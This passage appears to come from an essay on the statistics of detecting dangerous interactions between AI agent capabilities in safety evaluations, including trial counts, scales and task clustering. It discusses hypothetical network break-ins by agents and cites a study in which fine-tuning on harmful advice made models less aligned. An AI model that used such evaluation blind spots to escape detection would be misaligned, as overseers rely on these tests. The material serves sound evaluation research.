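| Parts the harm needs | *k*-way interaction | Full system against the average of all other cells | Full system against the sum of cells with one part missing | Full system against control |
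|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 784 | 262 | 441 | 196 |
| 3 | 3,136 | 448 | 784 | 196 |
| 4 | 12,544 | 837 | 1,225 | 196 |
| 5 | 50,176 | 1,619 | 1,764 | 196 |

The condition is strict because any baseline rate counts against it once for every part. VanderWeele and Richardson's example is a study of bladder cancer with three factors, smoking and two gene variants. People with all three had 6.3 times the odds of cancer of people with none, while people with exactly two had 1.3, 2.6 and 3.4 times the odds. The three smaller figures sum to 7.3, which is more than 6.3, so the estimates do not meet the condition for a harm that needs all three factors, even though the odds were highest with all three. The study was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 6.3 ran from 2.0 to 20.3. VanderWeele and Richardson derive more powerful tests for cases where a factor is known never to prevent the outcome.

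An evaluator who wants to know about every combination of five parts should probably compare each combination with the control instead of estimating the five-way interaction. Running 98 trials in each of the 32 cells takes 3,136 trials, a sixteenth of what the interaction needs, and measures every combination as precisely as the direct test measures one. However, making 31 comparisons instead of one raises the chance of a false positive.

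### Parts that prevent harm, and effects that reverse

The direct test can miss a danger if one part suppresses the harm from another. Suppose skill B includes an instruction to ask a person before scanning a network. The agent might then break in 40% of the time with A only, and never in the other three cells. The main effects are 20 points for A and −20 for B, and the interaction is −40, so a factorial experiment detects all three equally well. But the direct test compares 0% for the full system with 0% for the control, so it misses that a customer who deletes skill B's file gets an agent that breaks in 40% of the time.

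One capability's effect can also reverse when another is added. Suppose the success rate is 30% with neither A nor B, 10% with either one alone and 30% with both. This could happen if the scanner and the skill file work well together but either alone disrupts the agent's usual method. A lowers the rate by 20 points without B and raises it by 20 with B, so its main effect is zero, and so is B's. The interaction is 40 points, which takes only 196 trials to detect. However, an evaluator who screened the factors for main effects and tested interactions only among those that passed would discard both.

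A reversal takes few trials to detect because the effect appears in every cell. In the extreme version with *k* factors, the rate switches between two values 20 points apart whenever any one factor changes, and detecting the *k*-way interaction takes 196 trials for any *k*.

Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call reversals qualitative interactions and describe them as relatively rare. In their example, from a large study of British women, one type of hormone therapy was associated with a 54% higher risk of endometrial cancer among women of normal weight and a 33% lower risk among obese women. Their judgement rests mostly on epidemiology, so I would not assume it holds for AI agents. An exact cancellation like the one described earlier would be a coincidence in any field, but a partial reversal with small main effects and a large interaction can occur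 without one.

The usefulness of testing the full system directly depends on whether any part can prevent the harm. *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies individual cases by what would happen under each of the four combinations of two factors, A and B. Four yes-or-no outcomes make 16 types. If neither factor ever prevents the outcome, which is called monotonicity, only six types remain: the outcome never happens, always happens, needs A, needs B, needs either one, or needs both. This assumption is plausible for smoking, asbestos and lung cancer. If it held for agents, a low rate for the full system would guarantee a rate at least as low for every smaller combination, so one direct test would cover all 32 cells. But developers add some parts to prevent harm, and extra tools or instructions can distract an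 agent from the task.

Even with monotonicity, an interaction of zero doesn't mean that no task needs both parts. Here are two invented sets of tasks that both produce the additive rates of 10%, 20%, 20% and 30%:

| Type of task | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in every cell | 10% | 10% |
| Needs A | 10% | 0% |
| Needs B | 10% | 0% |
| Needs either one | 0% | 10% |
| Needs both | 0% | 10% |
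| Never succeeds | 70% | 70% |

Under monotonicity, the interaction equals the share of tasks that need both parts minus the share for which either part is enough. In the second set, these shares are equal, so the interaction is zero even though a tenth of the tasks succeed only with both parts.

Four success rates aren't enough to distinguish the two sets. Luo and colleagues had the same difficulty with lung cancer, since each person has only one history of smoking and asbestos exposure. They used a second health outcome and further assumptions to separate the types, and estimated that 71% of the cancers among people with both exposures required both exposures. An evaluator has an advantage because an agent can attempt the same task in all four cells. But both the classification and VanderWeele and Richardson's condition assume that a task always has the same result in a given cell. If an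 agent completes a task in three runs out of ten, the evaluator can estimate that task's success rate in each cell but can't assign the task to a type.

### Percentage points, ratios and log-odds

Box pointed out that changing the scale can create or remove an interaction. Suppose the success rate is 1% with neither part, 5% with either one alone and 21.7% with both. Logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, works with the logarithm of the odds, which are the success rate divided by the failure rate.

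| Scale | Rate predicted from the separate effects | Interaction at the actual 21.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 5 + 5 − 1 = 9% | Positive, 12.7 points |
| Log-odds | 21.5% (each part multiplies the odds by 5.2) | Almost none, 0.01 |
| Ratio of rates | 1% × 5 × 5 = 25% | Negative, 13% below the prediction |

A logistic regression fitted to these data would correctly show no interaction in the log-odds, even though the harm from the combination is more than twice the sum of its parts. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (2023) recommends a linear binomial model for testing additivity directly, because its interaction term is in percentage points. Evaluators can also convert logistic regression results back into rates.

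If two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the ratio scale or both, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains. The choice of scale should depend on the decision it informs. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (2020) favours the additive scale for public health because it shows whether two risks together produce more cases than they would separately. An evaluator who wants to know how many attacks would succeed has the same reason to use percentage points.

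A study of smoking and asbestos discussed by Berrington de González and Cox shows why it matters whether effects are expected to add or multiply. Compared with people who had neither exposure, lung cancer risk was 21.7 times as high for smokers, 10.2 times for people exposed to asbestos and 43.1 times for people with both. Adding the effects predicts 30.9, and multiplying them predicts 221.3. The observed 43.1 was significantly below the multiplicative prediction but not significantly above the additive one. The researchers wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed special help to stop smoking. Since the data were consistent with additivity, smoking seemed to cause about as many extra cancers per person among these workers as among anyone else, which argued against a special programme.

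The ratio scale is more natural for studying mechanisms that work in stages, as *Anterior Modifiers in the Emergence of Neurodevelopmental Disorders (AMEND)* argues for developmental conditions. Suppose an attack has two independent stages. Tool A raises the chance of getting into the network from 10% to 50%, and skill B raises the chance of then reaching the target file from 10% to 50%. The attack succeeds 1% of the time with neither, 5% with either one and 25% with both. In ratios there is no interaction. In percentage points, it is the product of the two improvements:

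(50% − 10%) × (50% − 10%) = 16 points

If each stage is impossible without its tool, the rates become 0%, 0%, 0% and 25%, which is a conjunctive pattern. So when a task has two steps and each tool makes one of them possible, the harm appears only in combination, even if A and B don't influence each other in any unusual way.

### Floors, ceilings and cells near zero

Success rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, and these limits themselves create interactions. *Interactions in Logit Regressions* (Simonsohn, 2017) gives the example of someone deciding whether to buy a house based on how much they like it and whether it is a good investment. The two considerations are independent, but if the person loves the house and is almost certain to buy it, a better investment value can hardly raise the probability. Simonsohn calls this a mechanical interaction, as opposed to a conceptual one, in which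 the factors influence each other. In one of his simulations, the conceptual interaction is positive, but near 100% the mechanical one outweighs it and the total interaction is −8 points.

Suppose an agent completes 50% of an evaluation's tasks with neither of two aids and 90% with either one alone. Each aid multiplies the odds of success by 9, and if it still does so when both are used, the agent completes 98.8%. The interaction in percentage points is then −31, so the aids appear to interfere with each other. Even a perfect score with both aids would give an interaction of −30, so every possible result would look like interference. To find out whether the aids reinforce each other, an evaluator would need harder tasks.

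Simonsohn recommends choosing the scale based on the question. Someone who wants to know how often the outcome will happen should include the mechanical part of the interaction, because the ceiling does limit how often it can happen. If the outcome is only a proxy for something else, as when a student's grade is used as a sign of effort, they should look at the conceptual part. Evaluators ask the first kind of question when they measure how often an agent completes these particular attacks, and the second when they ask whether two tools would reinforce each other on harder attacks.

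When harm rates are close to zero, an evaluation can miss an effect or make it seem to depend more on the combination of capabilities than it does. Suppose the true rate of harm is 0.1% with neither capability, 1% with either one alone and 9% with both, so that each capability alone makes the harm ten times as likely. With 50 trials per condition, about a third of such experiments will record no harm unless both capabilities are present, and typically four or five cases when they are. The harm would appear to need both capabilities, although either one alone is already dangerous on a large enough scale.

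The calculation of 784 trials for the two-factor pattern uses a σ of 50 points in every cell, which is far too high when rates are near 0%. If the true rates are 0%, 0%, 0% and 20%, outcomes in the first three cells don't vary, and the fourth cell has a σ of 40 points. The interaction's standard error is then 2.9 points instead of 7.1, so the formula overestimates how many trials are needed.

Using the observed rates to calculate the standard error has the opposite problem, because a cell with no successes then adds nothing to it. If the control produces no successes in 20 trials and the full system produces 4, the normal formula gives a difference of 20 points with a standard error of 8.9 points. The difference looks significant at 2.2 standard errors from zero, but Fisher's exact test, which works from the counts without assuming a bell curve, gives a *p*-value of 0.11. With the exact test,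 detecting a true difference between 0% and 20% with 80% power takes 39 trials of each system, or 78 in total instead of 196.

The main source of noise depends on the scale used to measure the interaction. With rates of 1%, 5%, 5% and 21.7%, detecting the 12.7-point interaction takes about 536 trials using each cell's true σ, compared with 1,944 if σ is assumed to be 50 points in every cell. Most of the noise in this percentage-point estimate comes from the cell with both parts on. On the log-odds scale, most of it comes from the cell with neither part, because the squared standard error of a log-odds is roughly one over the number of successes plus one over the number of failures, and the evaluator expects only one or two successes in that cell. The same 536 trials could reliably detect an interaction on this scale only if it multiplied the odds by about 19 or more. If a cell has no successes,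 its log-odds is minus infinity and the ordinary estimate of the interaction doesn't exist. When harms are rare, finding no significant interaction in a logistic regression is therefore very weak evidence of safety.

### A proof that safe parts can form an unsafe whole

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a formal proof that testing parts separately can't guarantee a system's safety. Spera models an agent as a set of capabilities, with rules of the form "an agent that has all of these capabilities also gains that one". To find which capabilities an agent can reach, Spera applies every rule whose conditions the agent meets, adds the new capabilities, and repeats until nothing changes. A set of capabilities is safe if this process never reaches a forbidden capability.

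The proof uses three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and a forbidden *f*, and one rule, that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together give *f*. An agent with only *u*₁ or only *u*₂ can't use the rule, so it is safe. If two such agents combine *u*₁ and *u*₂, the rule applies and they reach *f*. This can't happen when every rule has a single condition, because at least one of the agents could already reach alone whatever they can reach together.

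Spera acknowledges that the phenomenon is well known in logic and computer security, and claims only that applying it to AI agents is new. Spera's follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), translates the model into a simple form of Datalog, a language of logical rules for querying databases, and shows that the failure is a general feature of rules that require several conditions at once. It also proves that, in the worst case, an algorithm has to check every one of a rule's conditions to know whether it applies.

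The theorem shows that a system can be unsafe even if every part passed its test. To conclude that the system is safe, one must also know that no joint rule leads from its parts to a harm. The theorem needs only one counterexample, so it doesn't show how often real parts combine dangerously. Spera, who works for a company and has a provisional patent on the method, also examined 900 records of tool use from two public benchmarks and found joint conditions in 42.6% of them. These are ordinary dependencies. In Spera's travel booking example, an agent needs flight results, hotel results and the customer's profile before it can find the best price. The figure suggests that joint conditions are common in agents' work, but not that many of them lead to harm.

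The model also leaves out suppression, in which adding one capability takes another away. Another of Spera's theorems states that every subset of a safe set is safe, which holds only if suppression never happens. An agent whose skill file makes it ask for permission is a counterexample, because removing the file can make the agent unsafe. The paper also claims that capabilities bring diminishing returns, but its own three-capability example contradicts this. Adding *u*₁ or *u*₂ alone brings one capability, while adding both brings three.

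Spera assumes that a rule always works when its conditions are met. This is the most important simplification for statistical power, because one trial of each combination would then reveal every danger, and the only difficulty would be the number of combinations. Spera leaves rules that work only some of the time as an open problem. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ produced *f* in 1% of runs, an evaluator who tested that combination 50 times would still have a 60% chance of seeing no harm.

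## What can be varied in an AI experiment, and what counts as an observation

Two assumptions behind the formulas for power are unsafe for AI agents, namely that an evaluator can set each factor to a chosen level and that every trial is an independent observation. An evaluator can give an agent a capability by adding a component, training the model, or choosing another model that already has the capability, but each method also changes other things. Repeated runs of one task also provide less information than the same number of runs on different tasks, so a thousand trials may provide only as much information as a few hundred independent observations.

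### Switching tools, scaffolds and context

The most direct method is to keep the model fixed and vary the tools and files it is given. The evaluator runs the same tasks with and without the network scanner, and with and without the skill file, which makes four cells. If the agent starts each run with no memory of earlier runs, it can attempt the same task in all four.

This method doesn't show which part of adding a tool changed the result. Adding a scanner also adds its description to the agent's instructions, lengthens the text the model has to read, and gives it one more option at every step. If the break-in rate rises, the scan results may be responsible, or the description may have given the agent the idea of scanning. An evaluator can check this by adding a dummy tool with the same description that returns nothing useful.

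*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used a similar control. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, training them further on a limited set of examples of harmful medical advice, and measured how much more often they then gave self-interested answers. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason in writing before it answers. The harmful training had a large effect with reasoning off, but most of that effect disappeared with reasoning on. Kaplan then replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of meaningless filler. The filler hid roughly half as much of the effect as the model's own reasoning did, although this estimate is uncertain. Some of the effect of reasoning therefore seems to come from having a reasoning phase at all, whatever the model writes in it.

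Swapping scaffolds changes the prompts, tool handling and stopping rule all at once. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds on tasks from eight scientific domains, with more than 25,000 runs in total. In their statistical model, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the scaffold for 1.5%. They conclude that work on scaffolds alone cannot repair the failures they saw. However, a factor's share of the variance depends on how much its levels differ, and these two scaffolds were alike in running the model in a loop with standardised tools. In ClawsBench, adding a set of skills raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 8% to 55%, so I wouldn't take the 1.5% as typical of the effect of additions to a model.

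### Adding or removing a skill by training

An evaluator can't simply detach a capability that lies in the model's weights. They can add a skill by fine-tuning the model on examples of it, or try to remove one by unlearning, which is further training meant to make the model lose the skill.

Training usually has side effects, so the original model is a poor control. Kaplan's unmodified Qwen refused 87% of harmful requests, and after fine-tuning on entirely correct medical advice it refused 79%. With only 35 requests, that difference could easily be chance, but Kaplan cites earlier research in which harmless fine-tuning weakened a model's refusals. Kaplan therefore mainly compared models trained on harmful advice with a model trained on correct advice. Every training set had 6,000 examples built on the same questions, and only the share of harmful answers varied.

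Crossing two trained skills requires four models, trained on examples of skill A, skill B, both or neither. The model trained on both receives twice as much training as the models trained on one, and might behave differently for that reason even if the skills don't interact. Evaluators can avoid this by filling every training set to the same size with neutral examples. If they use unlearning instead, a model that fails the usual test questions may still have the skill and show it when asked in another way. The skill is then only partly off in the "off" condition, which makes the interaction look smaller than it is.

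Training is also partly random, so two fine-tunes on the same data can produce somewhat different models. If each cell contains only one trained model, the evaluator can't separate this randomness from the effect of the skill, and running more tasks on the same models doesn't help. Kaplan repeated a few of the fine-tunes with a different random seed. With reasoning on, training on only harmful advice made Qwen's answers on self-interest less aligned by 12.1 percentage points the first time and 12.4 the second. This suggests the variation was small in this case, but two runs are too few to measure it.

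A skill may have a different effect when it is supplied in a file than when it is trained into the weights. Kaplan also put 100 exchanges containing harmful medical advice into the conversation, without any fine-tuning. With reasoning on, this caused little or no change in self-interest, in a comparison that could reliably detect a change of 2.5 points. The fine-tuned model had seen 6,000 examples, so the difference may be due to the amount of material as well as the method.

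### Comparing models that already differ

The cheapest method is to use models that other people have already tested. Suppose an evaluator suspects that coding skill and networking knowledge are dangerous together. They could collect many models' scores on a coding test, a networking test and a set of break-in tasks, then fit a regression that predicts the break-in rate from the first two scores and their product. The product's coefficient estimates the interaction.

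Nobody assigned these skills to the models, so a model that codes well may also be larger, newer or from a different developer, and any of these differences could explain its break-in rate. The method also needs many models, because here each model is one observation. Ríos-García and colleagues have over 25,000 runs but only three models, so the runs give precise results for those three but little evidence about how skills combine across models in general. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, started with 548 configurations from a public leaderboard, each a model at one reasoning or effort setting. Only 96 had scores on all twelve of the study's benchmarks, and these came from 89 distinct models.

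Even a study with many observations can contain little information about an interaction if the researchers didn't choose the levels of the predictors. McClelland and Judd (1993), in *Statistical Difficulties of Detecting Interactions and Moderator Effects*, examined why psychologists often found interactions in experiments but rarely in field studies, where they observed people as they were. They simulated both kinds of study with 100 observations each, the same true interaction and the same amount of noise. In the experiments, each predictor was set to one of its two extreme values, with 25 observations at each of the four combinations. In the field studies, both predictors varied over the same range but followed a bell curve, so most observations were near the middle. The experiments detected the interaction 74% of the time and the field studies 9%.

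An interaction is easiest to detect in cases that are extreme on both predictors, and a bell curve contains few of them. McClelland and Judd calculated that the field studies would need about 1,900 observations to match the statistical power of 100 in the experiments. By the same ratio, 96 models with scores spread along a bell curve would provide about as much power as five models at the extremes.

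They found a similar loss in real data on 1,646 adolescents, where factors such as a supportive background might protect against the effect of risks. The estimated interaction was about as large as their theory allowed, since full protection removed almost all of the effect of risk. Yet it explained only 1% of the remaining variance, because no adolescent scored at the maximum on both scales. In an ideal experiment, the same interaction would have explained 22%, and 65 observations would have been enough to measure it equally well. A small share of explained variance is therefore weak evidence that an interaction is small.

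Testing only the strongest models, and leaving out older and weaker ones, restricts the range of capabilities in the sample, which lowers the power to detect interactions between them. *Statistical Power with Moderated Multiple Regression in Management Research* (Aguinis, 1995) reports a simulation with 300 observations in which power to detect a medium-sized interaction was 81%. When the sample came only from the top 80% of the range on one predictor, power fell to 51%.

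### Capabilities that rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Zhu found a mean rank correlation of 0.79 across the twelve benchmarks, and every pair correlated positively. One component explained 79.4% of the variance in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance across ten benchmarks and 156 models. Earlier studies reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found mean correlations of 0.56 and 0.73.

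Coding and networking scores are correlated across models, so few models are strong in one and weak in the other, and the "A only" and "B only" cells are nearly empty. McClelland and Judd show that this correlation can raise the power of the test for the product term, because it produces more models that are extreme on both scores. However, a significant product term is hard to interpret. If the two scores were identical, their product would be the square of either one, so a break-in rate that rises slowly at first and then quickly with general ability would look exactly like an interaction.

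The size of the problem is easy to calculate if the two scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*. Scaled to a variance of 1 for uncorrelated scores, the variation in the product that the separate scores don't explain is 1 + *r*². At a correlation of 0.79, this is 1.62, so the test appears to have gained power. But an evaluator who wants to rule out curvature must add the square of each score to the regression, and the variation left is then

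(1 − *r*²)² / (1 + *r*²)

which is about 0.087. The evaluator needs between 11 and 12 times as many models as they would if the scores were uncorrelated.

Capabilities are not perfectly correlated across models, and some of the variation between them is real. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes each model with one capability number, which predicts most benchmark scores well. It also cites an analysis with a second component that distinguishes models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. This profile is common in Anthropic's Claude models, so many of the models that would fill the sparse cells come from one developer and probably share other features. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. A correlation that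 low would make it much easier to separate the two skills, but the analysis included correlations based on as few as five models, so this one may be a fluke.

Newer models tend to be better at everything, which explains part of the correlation. In Zhu's data, a model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. After Zhu removed the trend over time, the share of common variance due to that factor fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the fall ran from −5 to 33 percentage points. Comparing only models released around the same time would reduce the confounding with release date, but would make the sample even smaller.

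### Measurement error in a product

Benchmark scores measure skills imperfectly, and the errors compound when the evaluator multiplies two of them. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that reflects real differences instead of measurement error. For standardised scores, Aguinis gives the reliability of a product as

(*r*² + *R*_A × *R*_B) / (*r*² + 1)

where *R*_A and *R*_B are the reliabilities of the two scores and *r* is their correlation. If both reliabilities are 0.8 and the scores are uncorrelated, the product has a reliability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Detecting the interaction then takes at least 1/0.64, or about 1.6, times as many models.

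When the two scores have a correlation of 0.79, the reliability of their product rises to 0.78. But this improvement comes from the ability the scores share, so it doesn't help distinguish an interaction from a curved relationship.

The outcome has measurement error too. In another simulation that Aguinis reports, with 300 observations and a large interaction, power was above 85% when all measurements were perfect but below 45% when their reliabilities were 0.8, a level that researchers in management and the social sciences usually consider acceptable. Turning a tool on or off avoids most of this problem because the evaluator knows whether the agent had the tool, although an agent that has the tool but doesn't use it has a similar effect to measurement error.

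Data from many models can still be useful for prediction. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, combined results from coding leaderboards and gave each model and each scaffold its own ability score. In their formula, the log-odds that an agent completes a task are

model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty

The formula can be used to predict how a model will do in a scaffold that nobody has tried it with, and these predictions are more accurate than a simple average for each task. But the formula assumes that a scaffold raises every model's log-odds by the same amount. It has no interaction term, so it can't predict that a particular model and scaffold will be unusually dangerous together. Its predictions can be accurate on average over many pairs and still be far off for a few of them.

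### Tasks, runs and clusters

When an evaluator switches tools on and off, the basic observation is the task. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions, because the aim is usually to measure a skill and not success on those particular questions. The variance of the average score then has two parts:

(variance of success rates across questions + σ²/*K*) / *n*

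Here *n* is the number of questions, *K* is the number of answers to each, and σ² is the average variance of answers to the same question. Collecting more answers per question reduces only the part of the total variance that comes from σ². In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so the variance across questions is 1/12 and σ² is 1/6. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but adding more can never cut it by more than two-thirds.

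Treating every answer as an independent observation exaggerates the precision. With 100 questions of this kind and ten answers to each, the usual formula for 1,000 independent trials gives a standard error of 1.6 points, but the correct figure is 3.2 points, the same as for 250 independent trials. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library that can avoid this error by treating all the answers to one question as a cluster. The library estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole clusters from the data instead of single answers.

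Different questions can form clusters as well. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage, and a model that misinterprets a passage is likely to miss several of them. Miller measured a standard error of 1.34 points for DROP after accounting for this clustering, compared with 0.44 when treating the questions as independent. The test's roughly 9,600 questions therefore carry only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, clustering changed the standard error by just 10%, so evaluators can't apply one correction to every benchmark.

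Kaplan wrote 30 basic questions about self-interest and had a model paraphrase each one six ways, giving 180 prompts. The analysis counts these as 30 observations because paraphrases of the same question tend to get similar answers. Results on agent tasks are also likely to be correlated if several tasks use the same practice network or the same type of security flaw.

If the evaluator only cares about the exact tasks in the test, variation across tasks doesn't matter and repeated runs are enough. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of solving specific important open problems. This could also apply to a security test that covers every known weakness in one company's network, but not if the evaluator wanted to know whether the agent could attack other networks.

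### Noise from questions and noise from answers

Miller's sample-size formula for comparing two models is also the starting point for planning a one-factor experiment, with the two cells in place of the two models. As with a single score, collecting more answers per question reduces only the noise from answers, not ω², the variance across questions in the gap between the two success rates. Miller chose plausible values for illustration, so the formula alone doesn't show which source of noise is usually larger.

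Wang measured the noise from answers and the noise from questions, using more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks. For models tested on the same questions, the noise from answers was typically larger. The table gives Wang's approximate figures for HumanEval, which has 164 questions, when a model's success rate is about 50%.

| Analysis | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|
| Ignores that the questions are the same, one answer each | 11 pp |
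| Ignores that the questions are the same, many answers averaged | 8 pp |
| Compares the models question by question, one answer each | 8 pp |
| Compares the models question by question, many answers averaged | 2–4 pp |

These are cut-offs for significance, so the minimum detectable effects are about 1.4 times as large. Matching the questions or averaging many answers helps only modestly alone, but doing both reduces the difference needed for significance by a factor of about three to six. Matching removes most of the noise from questions because similar models do poorly on the same questions. Averaging reduces the remaining noise, which comes mainly from answers.

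Averaging several answers per task can reduce the standard error even more when the two models are very similar. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model, using 500 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The standard error from variation between answers to the same task was about six times the standard error from the choice of tasks, so averaging 36 answers per task would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of what it is with one answer.

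Whether an agent with a tool and the same agent without it are an equally similar pair depends on the tool. If the scanner makes a few impossible tasks easy and leaves the rest unchanged, the gap varies greatly between tasks and ω² is large. Wang's results are therefore encouraging for small changes to an agent but may not apply to a capability that matters only for certain attacks.

An agent's scores can vary a lot between runs of the same configuration. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports 2,160 runs of each task across different configurations. On one task, promoter prediction, about 48% of the variance in scores came from differences between configurations and the rest from differences between runs of the same configuration. Scores from a single configuration had a standard deviation of about 11 points.

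That 48% is called the intraclass correlation, but other researchers use the term for a different comparison. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), it is the share of variance due to differences between tasks. A high value means that extra runs will do little to make the average score more precise, so the evaluator should add tasks instead. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, a high value means that the choice of configuration affects the score more than chance does. Neither number measures how much an interaction varies from task to task, which an evaluator needs to know to plan a test for that interaction.

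If another AI model grades the answers, its mistakes add noise too. Kaplan had the grader score the same 600 replies twice, and it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. The grader contributed between 2% and 16% of the variability in the comparisons, and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness. More questions would therefore improve precision much more than a better grader would. This repeat test measures only the grader's inconsistency, so it would miss an error that the grader makes every time.

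Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, to remove the randomness, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across a set of true/false questions. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, and sampling more answers per question can't reduce it.

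### Estimating the interaction task by task

An evaluator can extend Miller's comparison to an interaction by running every task in all four cells. Each task *i* then has its own difference of differences, calculated from its success rates:

*D*ᵢ = both − A only − B only + neither

The estimated interaction is the average of *D*ᵢ over all tasks. If one task is 30 points easier than another in every cell, those 30 points cancel. Differences in how much A or B helps with a task also cancel, as long as A's effect is the same with and without B, so only differences in the interaction remain.

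Let τ be the standard deviation of the true interaction across tasks, and let σ be the standard deviation between runs of the same task in the same cell. With *K* runs, each of the four success rates has a squared standard error of σ²/*K*, so the run-to-run noise contributes 4σ²/*K* to the variance of *D*ᵢ. The choice of tasks contributes τ². Averaging over *n* independent tasks divides the total by *n*:

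variance of the estimated interaction = (τ² + 4σ²/*K*) / *n*

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √((τ² + 4σ²/*K*) / *n*)

Suppose there are 100 tasks, and both τ and σ are 0.4, or 40 points. With one run per cell, or 400 runs in total, the variance is (0.16 + 0.64)/100 = 0.008, so the standard error is 8.9 points and the minimum detectable effect is 25 points. With 400 different tasks split between the four cells and a σ of 50 points, the minimum detectable effect was 28 points. Matching the tasks therefore doesn't help much with only one run per cell, because most of the noise comes from the individual runs.

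With ten runs per cell, the minimum detectable effect falls to 13 points. It can't fall below 11 points without more tasks, because τ²/*n* stays the same however many runs the evaluator adds. The table gives the minimum for other designs with the same τ and σ.

| Tasks | 1 run per cell | 5 runs per cell | 10 runs per cell | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 46 pp | 27 pp | 24 pp | 20 pp |
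| 100 | 25 pp | 15 pp | 13 pp | 11 pp |
| 300 | 14 pp | 9 pp | 8 pp | 6 pp |
| 1,000 | 8 pp | 5 pp | 4 pp | 4 pp |

A σ of 0.4 is probably a little high for ordinary benchmarks. Wang found that with one answer per question, the variance of the difference between two models is usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is one model's success rate. At a 50% success rate, this variance is 0.25. Because it includes both models' run-to-run noise, σ can't be more than about 0.35. Using 0.35 lowers the minimum for 100 tasks and one run per cell from 25 points to about 23. When the four cells have very different success rates, as when a harm is almost absent from three of them, the evaluator should replace 4σ² with the sum of the four cells' variances.

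A τ of 0.4 would arise in the extreme case where a fifth of the tasks succeed whenever both parts are present and never otherwise, while the remaining tasks always fail. The interaction is then 100 points for a fifth of the tasks and zero for the others, which gives an average of 20 points and a standard deviation of exactly 40. A harm that appears only when the parts are combined, and only on certain tasks, produces a large τ.

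The average interaction can be small even when the combination of capabilities is very dangerous on a few tasks. Those tasks are hard to find because the estimate for a single task doesn't benefit from averaging over the others. With a σ of 40 points and ten runs per cell, a single-task estimate has a standard error of 25 points and a minimum detectable effect of 71 points. Analysing all the tasks together in a hierarchical model can improve these estimates.

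The best number of runs per task depends on what each costs. If tasks are free, one run per cell is always the most efficient choice. Running 100 tasks ten times per cell takes 4,000 runs and can detect an interaction of 13 points, whereas running 1,000 tasks once per cell takes the same number and can detect 8. But a realistic practice network may take weeks to build. If a task costs *c* times as much as a run, minimising the variance for a fixed budget gives

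*K* = (σ/τ) × √*c*

When σ and τ are equal and building a task costs as much as 100 runs, the evaluator should do about ten runs per cell. The evaluator can estimate σ and τ from a pilot study, which needs at least two runs per cell to separate them. The final analysis doesn't need separate estimates, because the standard deviation of the observed *D*ᵢ values, divided by √*n*, already includes both kinds of noise.

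This shortcut assumes the tasks are independent. Suppose the 100 tasks use 20 practice networks, five on each, and the interactions for tasks on the same network have a correlation of 0.5. The contribution of τ² to the variance is then 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large as with independent tasks. With ten runs per cell, the minimum detectable effect rises from 13 points to 21, and adding more tasks on the same networks would lower it only slowly.

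The evaluator should also run the four cells at the same time and on the same equipment. Kaplan found that readings of an unchanged model differed by up to about 3 points between servers. A change of that size in the "both" cell alone would appear as a 3-point interaction, and more runs would not remove it. Developers may also change a model behind an online service without changing its name. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. An evaluator who had tested the separate tools in the first month and the combination in the third could easily have mistaken this change for an interaction.

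## What experiments that cross models, scaffolds and contexts have found

Three experiments from 2026 vary several parts of an AI system in combination and report enough detail to work out which interactions they could have detected. The largest has at least 500 questions per benchmark in most of its cells, and the smallest has 20 tasks. All three report at least one interaction larger than the main effects around it, but the smaller experiments could have detected only very large ones.

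### One scaffold, opposite effects on two models

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, crossed six models with four ways of running them, on 2,617 test items from four benchmarks:

- BBQ, 800 items on social bias
- TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions
- XSTest and OR-Bench, 500 prompts that test whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones
- a sycophancy test of 500 items, in which a user expresses an opinion and the model can agree or resist

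In the "direct" configuration, the model receives the item and answers it. ReAct lets the model reason in a loop and call simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent configuration, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, and the first copy may revise it. Map-reduce splits the item into sub-questions, answers them in separate calls, and combines the results in a final call.

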